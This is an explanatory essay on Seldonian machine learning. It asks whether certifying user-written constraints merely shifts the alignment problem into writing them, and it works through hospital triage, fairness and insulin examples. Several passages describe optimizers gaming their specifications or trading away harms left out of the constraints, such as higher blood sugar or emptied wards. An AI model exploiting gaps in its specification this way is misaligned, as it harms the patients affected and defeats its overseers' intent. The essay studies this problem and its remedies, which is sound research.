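# Does certifying user-specified constraints move the alignment problem into writing the constraint?

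## The guarantee and the objection to it

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that lets its user define an undesirable behavior and guarantees, with a probability the user chooses, that the system it trains will not show more of that behavior than the definition allows. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) introduced the term and a general framework for building such algorithms. The name honors Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Later papers have extended the framework to keep a model fair when it is trained in one city and used in another with different demographics, to defend the guarantee against corrupted training data, and to check proofs of the guarantee by machine. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, a software library for these algorithms, lists these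 papers.

One objection to the guarantee is that someone still has to think of every behavior worth forbidding and define each one numerically. If that is the hard part of controlling an AI system, then a method that takes the definitions as given certifies the easy part and leaves the hard part to its user. The strength of this objection depends on exactly what the algorithm guarantees.

### What the algorithm guarantees

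Most machine learning algorithms search a set of possible systems for the one that scores best on an objective chosen by a researcher, such as predictive accuracy. Someone who wants to forbid something under this approach can remove the offending systems from the set, which requires knowing which ones they are, or subtract a penalty from the score, which requires knowing how large to make it. Thomas and colleagues distinguish the designer, who builds the algorithm, from the user, who applies it and may know a lot about medicine but little about statistics. In their framework, the user states a limit and the designer's algorithm has to satisfy it.

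The formal version needs four symbols. D is the data. The algorithm is a, so a(D) is the system that results from training on D. The measure g turns a trained system into a number that rises with the undesirable behavior, and UMass Amherst, in a tutorial on the framework, fixes where the line falls: a system behaves undesirably if and only if g is above zero. Delta (δ) is the largest probability the user accepts that the algorithm returns such a system. An algorithm is Seldonian if, for every constraint the user sets,

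Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

In this formula, only the training data D is random. A given trained system either violates the constraint or does not, though we may not know which. If one drew a large number of training sets from the same source and trained a system on each, at most roughly 100δ% of the resulting systems would violate the constraint. When a user sets several constraints, the guarantee applies to each separately, with its own δ. Five constraints at δ = 0.05 each therefore leave up to a 25% chance that at least one fails, unless the user combines them into a single constraint or chooses a smaller δ for each.

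The formula is a condition on the algorithm a, so the designer has to ensure that it holds before anyone supplies the data D, for a whole class of measures that users might pick later. The usual method splits the data in two. The algorithm uses one part to choose a candidate, the system expected to score best on the objective among those that seem likely to satisfy the constraint. It then runs a safety test on the other part by computing a high-confidence upper limit on g for the candidate, and returns the candidate only if this limit is at or below zero. The simplest regression algorithm that Thomas and colleagues describe uses 20% of the data to choose the candidate and 80% to test it. The separation matters because a candidate chosen with the help of the test data could look safer on those data than it is.

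If a candidate fails the safety test, the algorithm returns No Solution Found instead. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, gives two reasons why this happens. The user may have asked for the impossible, since several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, or may have asked for more confidence than a small data set can support. Thomas and colleagues leave open how an algorithm could tell the user which reason applies.

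No Solution Found is defined as satisfying every constraint, so an algorithm that always returned it would be trivially Seldonian but useless. Returning it is safe only when the user can revert to something acceptable, such as an existing treatment plan. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable when the algorithm must produce a decision.

### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital wants a model to decide which emergency patients to admit and which to send home. The objective is to avoid unnecessary admissions. The hospital's safety lead, the user in this example, writes one constraint: at most 2% of patients may have harm on record after the model sends them home. So g is the rate of recorded harm minus 0.02. She sets δ to 0.05, which means she accepts a 5% risk of ending up with a model that exceeds the 2% limit in use.

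For the safety test, each patient in the held-out data scores 1 if the candidate would send them home and harm follows on the record, and 0 otherwise. (The example assumes that the records reveal how every patient would have fared under the candidate's decision. Real hospital records often do not.) The test then needs a bound that relates the average in the sample to the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values within a fixed range, provides one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is no higher than

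sample rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ),

where m is the number of patients in the test. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Suppose the candidate's rate of recorded harm in the sample is 1.3%, comfortably under the limit. Then:

| Patients in the test | Sample rate | Margin | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3% | √(3.00 / 20,000) ≈ 1.2% | about 2.5% | No Solution Found |
| 40,000 | 1.3% | √(3.00 / 80,000) ≈ 0.6% | about 1.9% | candidate returned |

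The model and its observed harm rate are the same in both rows. At the confidence the safety lead asked for, 10,000 patients are too few to rule out a true rate above 2%, but 40,000 are enough. The minimum at this observed rate is about 30,600. Even a candidate with no recorded harm would fail with fewer than about 3,750 patients. If the safety lead had set a stricter δ of 0.01, the 40,000-patient test would also have failed, with an upper limit just under 2.1%.

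These are large numbers for one hospital, especially since a 20/80 split requires 50,000 records in all to get 40,000 for the test. They are large partly because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution and therefore gives wide margins. Student's t-test, which is common in medical trials, accounts for how much the scores actually vary, and here they vary little because harm is rare. With only 10,000 patients, it would put the upper limit at about 1.5%, and the candidate would pass. But the t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. They use them for much of their own work and advise researchers to state the assumptions openly.

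At the end, the hospital gets a certificate that the constraint holds with probability at least 1 − δ under the method's assumptions. A hospital could easily read too much into this, because δ, here 5%, applies to a single run of the algorithm. If the hospital retrains every month on new data, the bound on the chance of deploying at least one violating model over the year is twelve times 5%, or 60%, which is too high to guarantee much. Thomas and colleagues point to statistical methods that might hold the total at δ over any number of runs, but leave them to future work.

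### What the certificate does not cover

Suppose the hospital runs the algorithm once on its 40,000 patients and receives a certified model. The objection is that the certificate is conditional on g. It doesn't cover anything g omits, and if g measures something incorrectly, the certificate applies only to that incorrect measure.

Let h be the measure the safety lead would have written if she had thought of everything and been able to observe it. She wants h(a(D)) ≤ 0 to be probable, but the guarantee is only that g(a(D)) ≤ 0 is probable. To conclude anything about h, she also needs to argue that a system that satisfies g will satisfy h, and the safety test doesn't help with that argument. More data shrink the margin in the table toward zero but don't bring g any closer to h.

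In the triage case, g could miss much of the harm the safety lead wants to limit. A patient whom the model admits needlessly and who catches an infection on the ward scores 0, because g counts only patients sent home. A patient who goes home, collapses, and ends up in another hospital also scores 0 if that hospital's records never reach this one. If the records miss half of all harm after discharge, a recorded rate of 1.3% means a real rate of 2.6%. The model then breaks the limit the safety lead had in mind, even though the certificate is still true. Thomas and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their insulin-dosing simulation, where the constraint covered only low blood sugar and the algorithm often lengthened the time with high blood sugar.

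The same objection applies to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. It also connects the Seldonian framework to the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it serves want, including things they would never think to write down. Much of the difficulty lies in specification, the step from what people want to something a machine can optimize. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how algorithms "game" their specifications, reaching the stated objective by means unrelated to what the operator wanted. A constraint is also a specification, since it states what a system must not do. This raises the suspicion that the Seldonian framework moves the alignment problem without making it smaller.

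To judge that, it helps to separate two tasks involved in "making the system safe". The statistical task is to take a definition of the undesirable behavior, use finite data from an unknown source to find a system that avoids it, and know how confident to be in the result. The specification task is to write a definition that captures what matters. The triage arithmetic is entirely part of the statistical task, while the choice of "recorded harm after being sent home" and of 2% is part of specification.

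### What the framework's authors claim and concede

Thomas and colleagues do not claim to have solved specification. Early in the report they write that the framework does not address how to give machines morality or human-like values, or how to avoid "undesirable behavior that the user never considered". The same disclaimer appears almost word for word in an earlier preprint by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), so it was not added later to answer critics. The preprint adds that in general nobody can guarantee that undesirable behavior will never occur, which is why the framework's guarantees are probabilistic.

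The supplement to the 2019 report lists the decisions facing a clinician who wants to use such an algorithm for insulin dosing. The clinician has to decide whether the constraint should forbid any increase in the average time with low blood sugar, and whether it should weight that time by severity. The clinician also has to decide whether a slight increase in mildly low readings is acceptable in return for a significant drop in high ones and, if so, what "slight", "mildly" and "significant" mean in numbers. The supplement describes all of this as "still up to the practitioner".

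Yet the same report presents it as a main achievement that what it calls the burden of keeping an algorithm "well-behaved" passes from the user to the designer. This claim seems at first to conflict with the disclaimer. If the user must still decide what bad behavior is, and bears the consequences of forgetting something, what burden has passed to the designer?

The answer depends on what "well-behaved" means. If it means that the system respects the limit the user stated, the claim is right and the shift is real. Under the standard approach, the safety lead would have to express her limit as a penalty weight, which sets how many avoided admissions offset one harmed patient on the scale of whatever score the algorithm maximizes. She could not tell which weight keeps the harm rate under 2% without much more analysis, and a weight that works on one data set may fail on the next. The 2% limit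 is a number she can defend to colleagues, in a unit they all understand. The designer now has to produce a model that meets it.

If "well-behaved" means the system does nothing the user would object to, the claim is false, as the disclaimer makes clear. UMass Amherst describes the aim of the research as making algorithms "obedient", which is more accurate. An obedient triage model keeps recorded harm under 2%, as the constraint requires, but the constraint doesn't cover infections on the ward.

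So the statistical burden moves to the designer, while the user still has to specify the constraint. The framework makes that somewhat easier. She has to recognize harm but need not know which model settings cause it. In one version of the interface she marks past outcomes as acceptable or not, and in another she types a formula. She also has to describe only what must not happen, which is a smaller task than describing everything she wants. But the interface only helps her express her definition of harm and doesn't improve the definition itself.

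"Moves" may also be the wrong word, because the standard approach already needs a specification, inside the objective. In their preprint, Thomas and colleagues warn that an objective that looks reasonable can produce unacceptable behavior. A safety lead who used a penalty instead would still have had to define harm, and could have forgotten the ward infections just as easily. The framework handles the statistics and leaves the definition of harm in a written limit, which colleagues can dispute as they cannot dispute a weight buried in an objective. However, people may trust a poor g with a 95% certificate more than they would trust a model with no certificate. This is a conjecture, and the 2019 experiments, which used student records and a simulator, cannot settle it.

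The safety lead at the hypothetical hospital therefore no longer has to handle the statistics, but she still has to decide which harms belong in the constraint, since harm after discharge was only the first that came to mind, and what limit to set for each. She also has to find out whether the hospital's data include all of the harm or only the part that was recorded, and whether a model could meet the 2% limit in a way that defeats its purpose. It also remains to be settled who, apart from the person who wrote the constraint, will check it.

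## What the algorithm does for the user

When a model trained in the standard way does harm, its user has to work out why. Thomas and colleagues show how hard this can be with an invented example that uses one of the simplest methods in statistics, fitting a straight line. A company predicts job applicants' aptitude from a single number for résumé quality. It has records of 1,000 past applicants, half in group A and half in group B. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise. Although the model has no access to an applicant's group, its predictions are on average too low for group A and too high for group B, and the average errors of the two groups differ by 0.67 on a scale from −3 to 3.

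The gap comes from the objective, which is to minimize squared error. Because résumé scores are noisy, the line with the smallest squared error pulls every prediction toward the overall average, which is zero. With unlimited data, the fitted line is ŷ = ⅔x. People in A, whose aptitude averages 1, get predictions that average ⅔, and people in B get −⅔ instead of −1. The average errors are therefore −⅓ and +⅓, so more records would not close the 0.67 gap. The other usual explanations don't apply either, because neither group is a minority, the recorded aptitudes are accurate, and a straight line is the best possible shape for these data.

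The user of a Seldonian algorithm doesn't need to know any of this. She sets g to the size of the gap minus the largest gap she will accept, and the algorithm has to find a line that passes the safety test. She also doesn't need to know how applicants are distributed. She would if she tried to rule out lines with too large a gap in advance, because the size of a line's gap depends on who applies. Most methods of chance-constrained optimization, an older field that also limits the probability of a bad outcome, require the same knowledge.

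This requires more data. Thomas and colleagues set the largest acceptable gap at 0.1 and ran 200 trials at each sample size. The version using Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of the trials, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

### Why a penalty sets no limit

When the objective includes a penalty for harm, the algorithm maximizes benefit − λ × harm, where λ is the penalty weight. A larger λ generally means less harm, but the user cannot tell from λ how much harm will remain.

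Suppose the hospital has to choose between two triage models. For every 10,000 patients, the cautious model avoids 2,000 needless admissions, and 150 patients come to harm after it sends them home. The bold model avoids 5,000 admissions, and 250 patients come to harm. With λ = 20, the cautious model scores 2,000 − 20 × 150 = −1,000 and the bold model scores 5,000 − 20 × 250 = 0, so the algorithm picks the bold one, with a harm rate of 2.5%. With λ = 40, the scores are −4,000 and −5,000, so it picks the cautious one. The calculation doesn't include the safety lead's 2% limit, so she has to choose a λ that enforces it. Here any λ above 30 does, but she can only work that out if she already knows how both models perform. If the bold model could avoid 6,500 admissions among next year's patients and harm stayed the same, the choice would flip at 45, and λ = 40 would select the model that breaks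 her limit.

A penalty also applies only to the harm that shows up in the sample. If a small data set contains no harm under a dangerous model, the penalty is zero however large λ is. In the applicant example, Thomas and colleagues found that keeping the average gap under 0.1 took a λ of about 4.9. They needed far more data to find that value than a real user would have. The penalized method returned a line every time, and on small samples its gap often exceeded the limit.

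Tuning penalty weights gets harder as requirements accumulate. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a character in a simulated game using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They gave each requirement a penalty and tried seven weights for each, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward.

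| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the main task well |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both requirements and did the main task well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did the main task well |

A finer grid or an expert's guess might have found a good combination, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expertise relieves some of the burden. Their algorithm instead lets the user state the rates directly. During training, it raises the weight on any requirement the character violates and lowers it once the character complies. This removes the tuning, but the algorithm runs no safety test on held-out data and so provides no certificate.

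### Predicting grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on records from 43,303 students in Brazil. They used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a four-point scale. They trained three standard models: a linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. On average, all three predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the two average errors differed by 0.27 or 0.28 points. UMass Amherst rounds this to 0.3 and calls it significant discrimination. If a university filtered applications by such predictions, some women would lose places to men who would earn lower grades.

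Thomas and colleagues then set a constraint that the gap may be at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05. Their quasi-Seldonian regression uses the t-test, so it keeps the gap within the limit with approximately 95% probability. It produced a gap of 0.03 and never returned No Solution Found. Its squared error was slightly higher than that of the standard models, and they warn against interpreting the result as better predictions for everyone.

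They also ran a penalized regression. With λ = 0.1 the gap was 0.26, hardly better than with no penalty, and with λ = 1 it was 0.04. So a penalty can make the gap small if the user finds the right weight. But they judged from the spread of the results that even at λ = 1 the gap would exceed 0.05 more than 5% of the time.

Despite the large number of students, this experiment is a weak test of the guarantee. Each run trained on all the students but one and predicted the grade of the one left out, so the 43,303 training sets were almost identical. The results are therefore little help in estimating how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data. They do show that a real data set of this size can support a useful limit with a small loss of accuracy.

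### Five definitions of fairness

A second experiment tested the failure rate directly. Thomas and colleagues changed the task to a yes-or-no prediction, whether a student's average would reach 3.0, and enforced five definitions of fairness in turn:

| Definition | What the constraint compares between men and women | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the shares predicted to reach 3.0 | At least 0.80 |
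| Demographic parity | Difference between those shares | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Difference in how often the model wrongly predicts a low grade for students who reach 3.0 | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | Difference in how often it wrongly predicts a high grade for students who do not | 0.20 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error together | 0.35 |

For each definition of fairness, the experiment used 250 training sets of each size and tested the resulting models on other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. The standard classifiers, which ignore fairness, usually broke it at every training-set size.

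Thomas and colleagues also ran two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, with several settings each. Both violated at least one of the five definitions. The comparison is partly unfair to them because Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact, and the Fairlearn code covered only demographic parity and equalized odds. For the other three definitions, Thomas and colleagues had Fairlearn enforce equalized odds. But on small samples, both methods often returned unfair models even under definitions they were built for. The Seldonian algorithms often returned No Solution Found on such samples, and the models they did return were sometimes less accurate. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms matched the accuracy of the best alternatives.

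The user has to choose a definition of fairness, and choosing one can rule out others. In the résumé example, she might want the two groups to have equal average predictions and equal average errors. Average aptitude differs by 2 between the groups, so the gap in errors always equals the gap in predictions minus 2. If one gap is near zero, the other is near 2 in size. A Seldonian algorithm given both constraints would, with high probability, return No Solution Found. It cannot determine which of the two matters more for hiring.

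### Limits relative to current practice

Choosing a number such as 2% is difficult for a user who doesn't know what is achievable. If no triage policy can get below 2.5%, the safety lead has asked for the impossible, and if the doctors already achieve 1%, she has permitted the model to do worse than they do. The framework allows her to set the limit relative to current practice instead:

g = (harm rate under the new model) − (harm rate under current practice).

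The insulin constraint used current practice as its limit. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas phrases it as an instruction to the machine: "don't make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia", which is dangerously low blood sugar. The user doesn't have to specify an acceptable rate, and the limit is always possible to meet because current practice meets it exactly.

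This kind of constraint is easier to write but harder to certify, since the algorithm has to estimate two unknown rates. In the version that Thomas and colleagues used for insulin, a candidate passes only if its highest plausible harm rate is no higher than the lowest plausible rate under current practice. Suppose the doctors' true rate is 2%, the same as the safety lead's original limit, and the sample rates are 2% for the doctors and 1.3% for the candidate. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ split evenly between the two estimates, the test needs about 150,600 patients, compared with 30,600 for the fixed limit. The t-test would need far fewer in both cases.

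The other drawback is that a relative limit carries over any problems with current practice. If the doctors' decisions lead to recorded harm for 4% of patients, a model at 3.9% satisfies the constraint. A hospital that has never examined its own rate could certify such a model without anyone having decided that 4% was acceptable.

### Whether a constraint is easier to write than an objective

The argument for constraints rests partly on evidence that people are bad at writing objectives. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving. For eight of the papers, authors explained how they had arrived at their reward, and in every case they had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the reward together with the other settings that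 define the learning problem, such as the length of a time step. For the other nine, the study's researchers had to get the full details from the authors.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched experts write rewards in a controlled study. The experts fitted their rewards too closely to the conditions in which they tuned them. They also tended to base rewards on how good each action was in each situation, although the algorithm maximizes the total over a whole run. If every step toward a goal earns a point, for instance, a system can score more by stepping back and forth than by arriving. A limit on the share of patients harmed avoids this mistake because it counts outcomes instead of adding up points.

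Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The participants watched 15 pairs of video clips in which an expert had marked the better landing. Five of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip. The other six also saw a score from −1 to 1 for how well their weights reproduced the expert's choices. The researchers then trained landers on the final weights and counted how often the landers touched down on the pad.

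Landers trained on the unaided participants' weights succeeded 20% of the time, and those trained on weights chosen with the help of the score succeeded 63% of the time. The unaided group adjusted its weights 50 times on average and the other group 44 times. The 20% average has a standard error of 0.20, which is what would result if one set of weights always worked and four never did. With groups this small, the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, all the participants knew the lander was supposed to reach the pad, and most of the unaided ones apparently failed to express that in weights. A constraint would let them state it directly as a success rate.

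The score is only as good as the expert's choices. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), which introduced the score, warns that it may mislead when the stated preferences differ from what the person actually believes. Earlier tests of the score were also easier because participants only chose between two finished reward functions.

Constraints can also be hard to write. According to Roy and colleagues, a limit on an arbitrary cost scale is hard to choose by intuition, and other researchers had to train a system without constraints first to see what range of values was normal. They avoid this by limiting only how often an event occurs. Their game character could satisfy each of five such limits separately. With all five imposed at once, it satisfied them but failed the main task entirely. It succeeded only after they added a constraint that it must reach its goal in 99% of episodes.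 The constraints interacted in a way that was not apparent from any single one, so someone had to notice the failure and write another.

None of these studies had one group write constraints and another write objectives for the same task, so the evidence that constraints are easier is indirect. The simulations also leave out much of what makes the hospital's problem hard. The game records every step onto lava, and Muslimani and colleagues explicitly assume that the eight features they supplied are enough to describe the goal. These experiments test whether people can turn a known aim into numbers, and the results on that narrow question favor constraints. Because the researchers decided in advance which behaviors mattered, the experiments cannot show whether a safety lead would overlook a harm.

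### What the user still decides

The user no longer has to find the cause of the harm, learn the data's distribution or search for weights, but she still has to choose δ, the limit and the measure g.

Of these, δ is probably the easiest. The certificate allows a 5% risk of violation and doesn't limit how badly a violating model may behave, but large violations are much less likely than small ones. In the 40,000-patient test, a candidate passes only if its rate of recorded harm in the sample is below about 1.39%. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model with a true rate of 3% would score that low less than once in a billion tests. Most of the 5% risk therefore comes from models only slightly above 2%. The safety lead can take that into account when she chooses δ.

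The limit needs more thought, because the algorithm isn't designed to reduce harm further once a model satisfies it. Thomas and colleagues observe that, with plenty of data, their regression algorithms tend toward gaps just under the permitted size, although the real aim is to discriminate as little as possible. They therefore built a version that keeps the safety test but adds a penalty to the objective. In the grade study, this version reduced the gap from 0.03 to 0.01 with a penalty weight of λ = 1. A badly chosen weight does less damage here because the safety test still applies. But the safety lead should expect a model with a 2% limit to end up near 2% unless she also adds a term to the objective that favors lower rates, and she should only write 2% if she could defend that rate to patients.

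The limit can also be too loose to mean much. Under the tolerance of 0.15 for demographic parity, a model that predicts good grades for 60% of men and 46% of women is acceptable. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm would have enforced a tolerance of 0.5 just as reliably. They chose their tolerances for illustration and expect the application to determine them in practice.

Choosing g is the hardest of the three choices and the one the experiments test least. Fairness researchers had defined and debated all five measures used in the grade study before Thomas and colleagues enforced them. The safety lead has to make her own list of what can go wrong in triage before she can choose a measure for any of it.

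## Listing the harms to constrain

Thomas and colleagues listed only one harm to constrain in their insulin simulation. The simulated patient had type 1 diabetes and ate three meals a day of random size at random times. A formula called a bolus calculator set the insulin dose before each meal. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over the long term. The formula has two settings that someone must tune for each patient. A physician supplies a range for them, and the algorithm can keep that range or replace it with one of 27 narrower ranges inside it.

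The objective penalized every minute that blood sugar was off target, counting a low reading twice as heavily as an equally distant high one. The constraint required that low blood sugar, weighted by severity, not increase, with δ = 0.05. In 200 trials the algorithm never violated this constraint. A standard algorithm with the same objective and no constraint often did when it had little data. However, the new settings often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues call this undesirable but point out that they had not instructed the algorithm to avoid it.

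High blood sugar was not missing from the problem, since the objective penalized it. But an objective can trade one harm for another, and because low blood sugar counted double, the trade here favored more high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues then tried three other constraints, with 32 trials each instead of 200:

| What must not increase | What the algorithm did |
|---|---|
| Time with low blood sugar | Returned new settings, but needed more data |
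| Time with high blood sugar | Returned No Solution Found in every trial |
| The objective's combined penalty for both | Changed the settings only when the combined penalty would fall, with at least 95% probability |

The refusals were correct. Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 narrower ranges and found that each would either lengthen the time with high blood sugar or do worse on the objective. A physician could not run this check on a real patient. Mapping how different settings perform for this one simulated patient took 44,000 simulations.

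The combined penalty is one possible answer to how much low blood sugar a clinician should accept in return for less high blood sugar. It weights the two at a ratio of two to one and permits any exchange that lowers the total. A clinician who thinks the ratio should be five to one has to write a different constraint.

The result also depended on the starting point. The physician's range already contained nearly optimal settings, so most changes reduced one harm by increasing the other. In another run, Thomas and colleagues started from a much worse range that caused both low and high blood sugar. Although the algorithm was constrained only on low blood sugar, it reduced high blood sugar too. An unlisted harm is therefore more likely to increase when current practice is good, because fewer changes reduce one harm without increasing another.

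### Why omitted harms get worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this for objectives. In their model, a person values a fixed number of attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that leaves out at least one attribute, and the machine keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the highest achievable.

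If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Driving an attribute to its floor may do little harm, but a second theorem gives a condition under which the loss becomes unlimited. Roughly, the condition is that, for any level of value to the person, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Among the possible states at or above the level, one then scores highest on the machine's objective. If the floor is low enough, the machine can score higher still by lowering an omitted attribute further, so a machine that keeps optimizing will end up below the level, whatever level the person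 chose. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds in a common situation, where each further unit of an attribute is worth less relative to the resources it uses.

To see how this works with a constraint, suppose the hospital has 100 units of staff effort to divide among follow-up calls to patients sent home (A), thorough assessments that avoid needless admissions (B), and care on the wards (C). The constraint is that A must get at least 30 units, and the objective counts only B. Let the true value of a division be √A + √B + √C, so that each activity has diminishing returns.

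| | A | B | C | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 20 | 40 | 17.1 |
| Partway | 30 | 35 | 35 | 17.3 |
| End | 30 | 70 | 0 | 13.8 |
| End, with a second floor of 30 on C | 30 | 40 | 30 | 17.3 |

At first the optimization helps, because B was getting too little effort. By the end the wards have nothing, and the hospital is worse off than when it started, although the constraint holds throughout. With logarithms in place of square roots, the value would fall without limit as C approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of content recommendation with four attributes, no matter which two the objective included.

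Their theorems are about objectives, so they do not apply directly to a Seldonian constraint. But the exchange argument still applies when the algorithm can improve the objective by taking resources from an attribute that appears in neither the constraint nor the objective. The floor on A doesn't prevent this, because the exchange doesn't change A.

The algorithm must also be able to make the exchange. The triage model decides only who goes home, so it cannot move nurses off the wards or change any harm that does not depend on who goes home. An algorithm that chooses among 27 options may never get near the extreme that the theorem describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that incompleteness alone does not make a specification unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. So the safety lead can use a measure g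 that differs in places from her ideal measure h, as long as she would accept every model that the algorithm could return under g.

Listing the harms is easier for a weak system than for a strong one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe. The paper's example is a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which would fall over and lie there. A triage model with two possible decisions per patient is much closer to the harmless end of this range, so its list of constraints can be shorter.

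### Why the list stays incomplete

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem in contracts for decades. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every circumstance, and almost no real contract does. Some gaps are oversights. Others exist because covering a rare case costs more than it is worth, or because no court could verify whether the case had occurred. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that objectives for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

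The safety lead could leave gaps in the list for several reasons. She might not think of patients who live alone. She might decide that a condition the hospital sees twice a year doesn't justify its own limit. Some harms, such as pain at home, may never be recorded. She may also prefer to start with a few constraints and revise them after six months.

Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. Law, custom and the worker's own sense of shame supply the missing term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to the alignment problem will need a way for machines to draw on these outside norms.

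A Seldonian algorithm checks candidates only against the constraints its user has written. It returns any candidate that passes the safety test, even one that breaks a rule nurses take for granted, such as not sending a confused patient home alone at night. The constraints therefore have to include rules that nobody would bother to write down for a person.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom on jobs where an employer can measure only some tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Constraints can have a similar effect. If the safety lead tightens the limit on harm after discharge from 2% to 1%, the model will probably have to admit more patients. More patients will then catch infections on the wards, a harm she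 has not limited. Here the constraint increases the unlisted harm, while the objective, which favors fewer admissions, would reduce it.

A stronger claim is that no list could ever be complete. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, treats the truth about harm as a random quantity O and its specification as I, and states that the information I carries about O is always less than the total information in O:

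I(O; I) < H(O).

The paper is a short outline of work in progress and gives the theorem without a full proof. Young derives it from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data cannot add information. But the inequality shows only that the left side is no greater than the right. The two sides differ exactly when someone who knows the specification is still uncertain about harm. A proof would have to show that this uncertainty remains, and ambiguity in O does not show it. Something uncertain can still be recorded completely, as when someone writes down the result of a coin toss.

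So the argument assumes that harm depends on context in a way no finite specification can capture. This is plausible, and Young notes that medicine has not fully specified harm after millennia of effort. But even if it is true, the inequality does not show whether the missing information matters. A specification could omit many trivial facts about patients and still exclude every dangerous triage model.

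### Harms that cannot all be limited

Entries on a list can also contradict each other, as the two fairness requirements in the résumé example did. The same can happen in triage. Suppose the safety lead wants the triage model to treat two groups of patients equally, and that 20% of the first group need admission but only 10% of the second do. She asks for equal error rates. In both groups, the model should admit 90% of the patients who need it and only 10% of those who don't. For 1,000 patients in each group, this gives:

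| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Need admission | 200 | 100 |
| Admitted and needed it | 180 | 90 |
| Admitted and did not need it | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the group admitted | 26% | 18% |
| Share of those admitted who needed it | 69% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but an admission now means something different for each group. A doctor who sees an admitted patient from the second group should expect the model to be wrong half the time. The safety lead might therefore add a constraint that the last row must be equal as well. No imperfect model can then meet all her demands, because

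odds that an admitted patient needed it = odds of need in the group × (90% ÷ 10%).

Equal error rates make the term in parentheses the same for both groups. The odds of need are 1 to 4 in the first group and 1 to 9 in the second, so the results must differ. Even with more data, the results can match only if the model never admits anyone needlessly or the two groups have the same level of need.

Constraints are easier to reconcile when they have tolerances. This model passes if the safety lead lets the groups differ by 20 percentage points in the last row, but fails if she allows 15. The model's admission rates for the groups differ by 8 points, within the 15 that Thomas and colleagues allowed for demographic parity in the grade study. They enforced their five definitions one at a time, so that experiment doesn't show how many one model could satisfy at once.

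Since No Solution Found can mean either a conflict or too little data, the safety lead should work through a table like this one before she collects more records. Then she has to decide which kind of equality matters more. For triage, she might keep only the requirement that patients who need admission have the same chance of getting it, because wrongly discharging a patient is the worst error.

### Going through the process step by step

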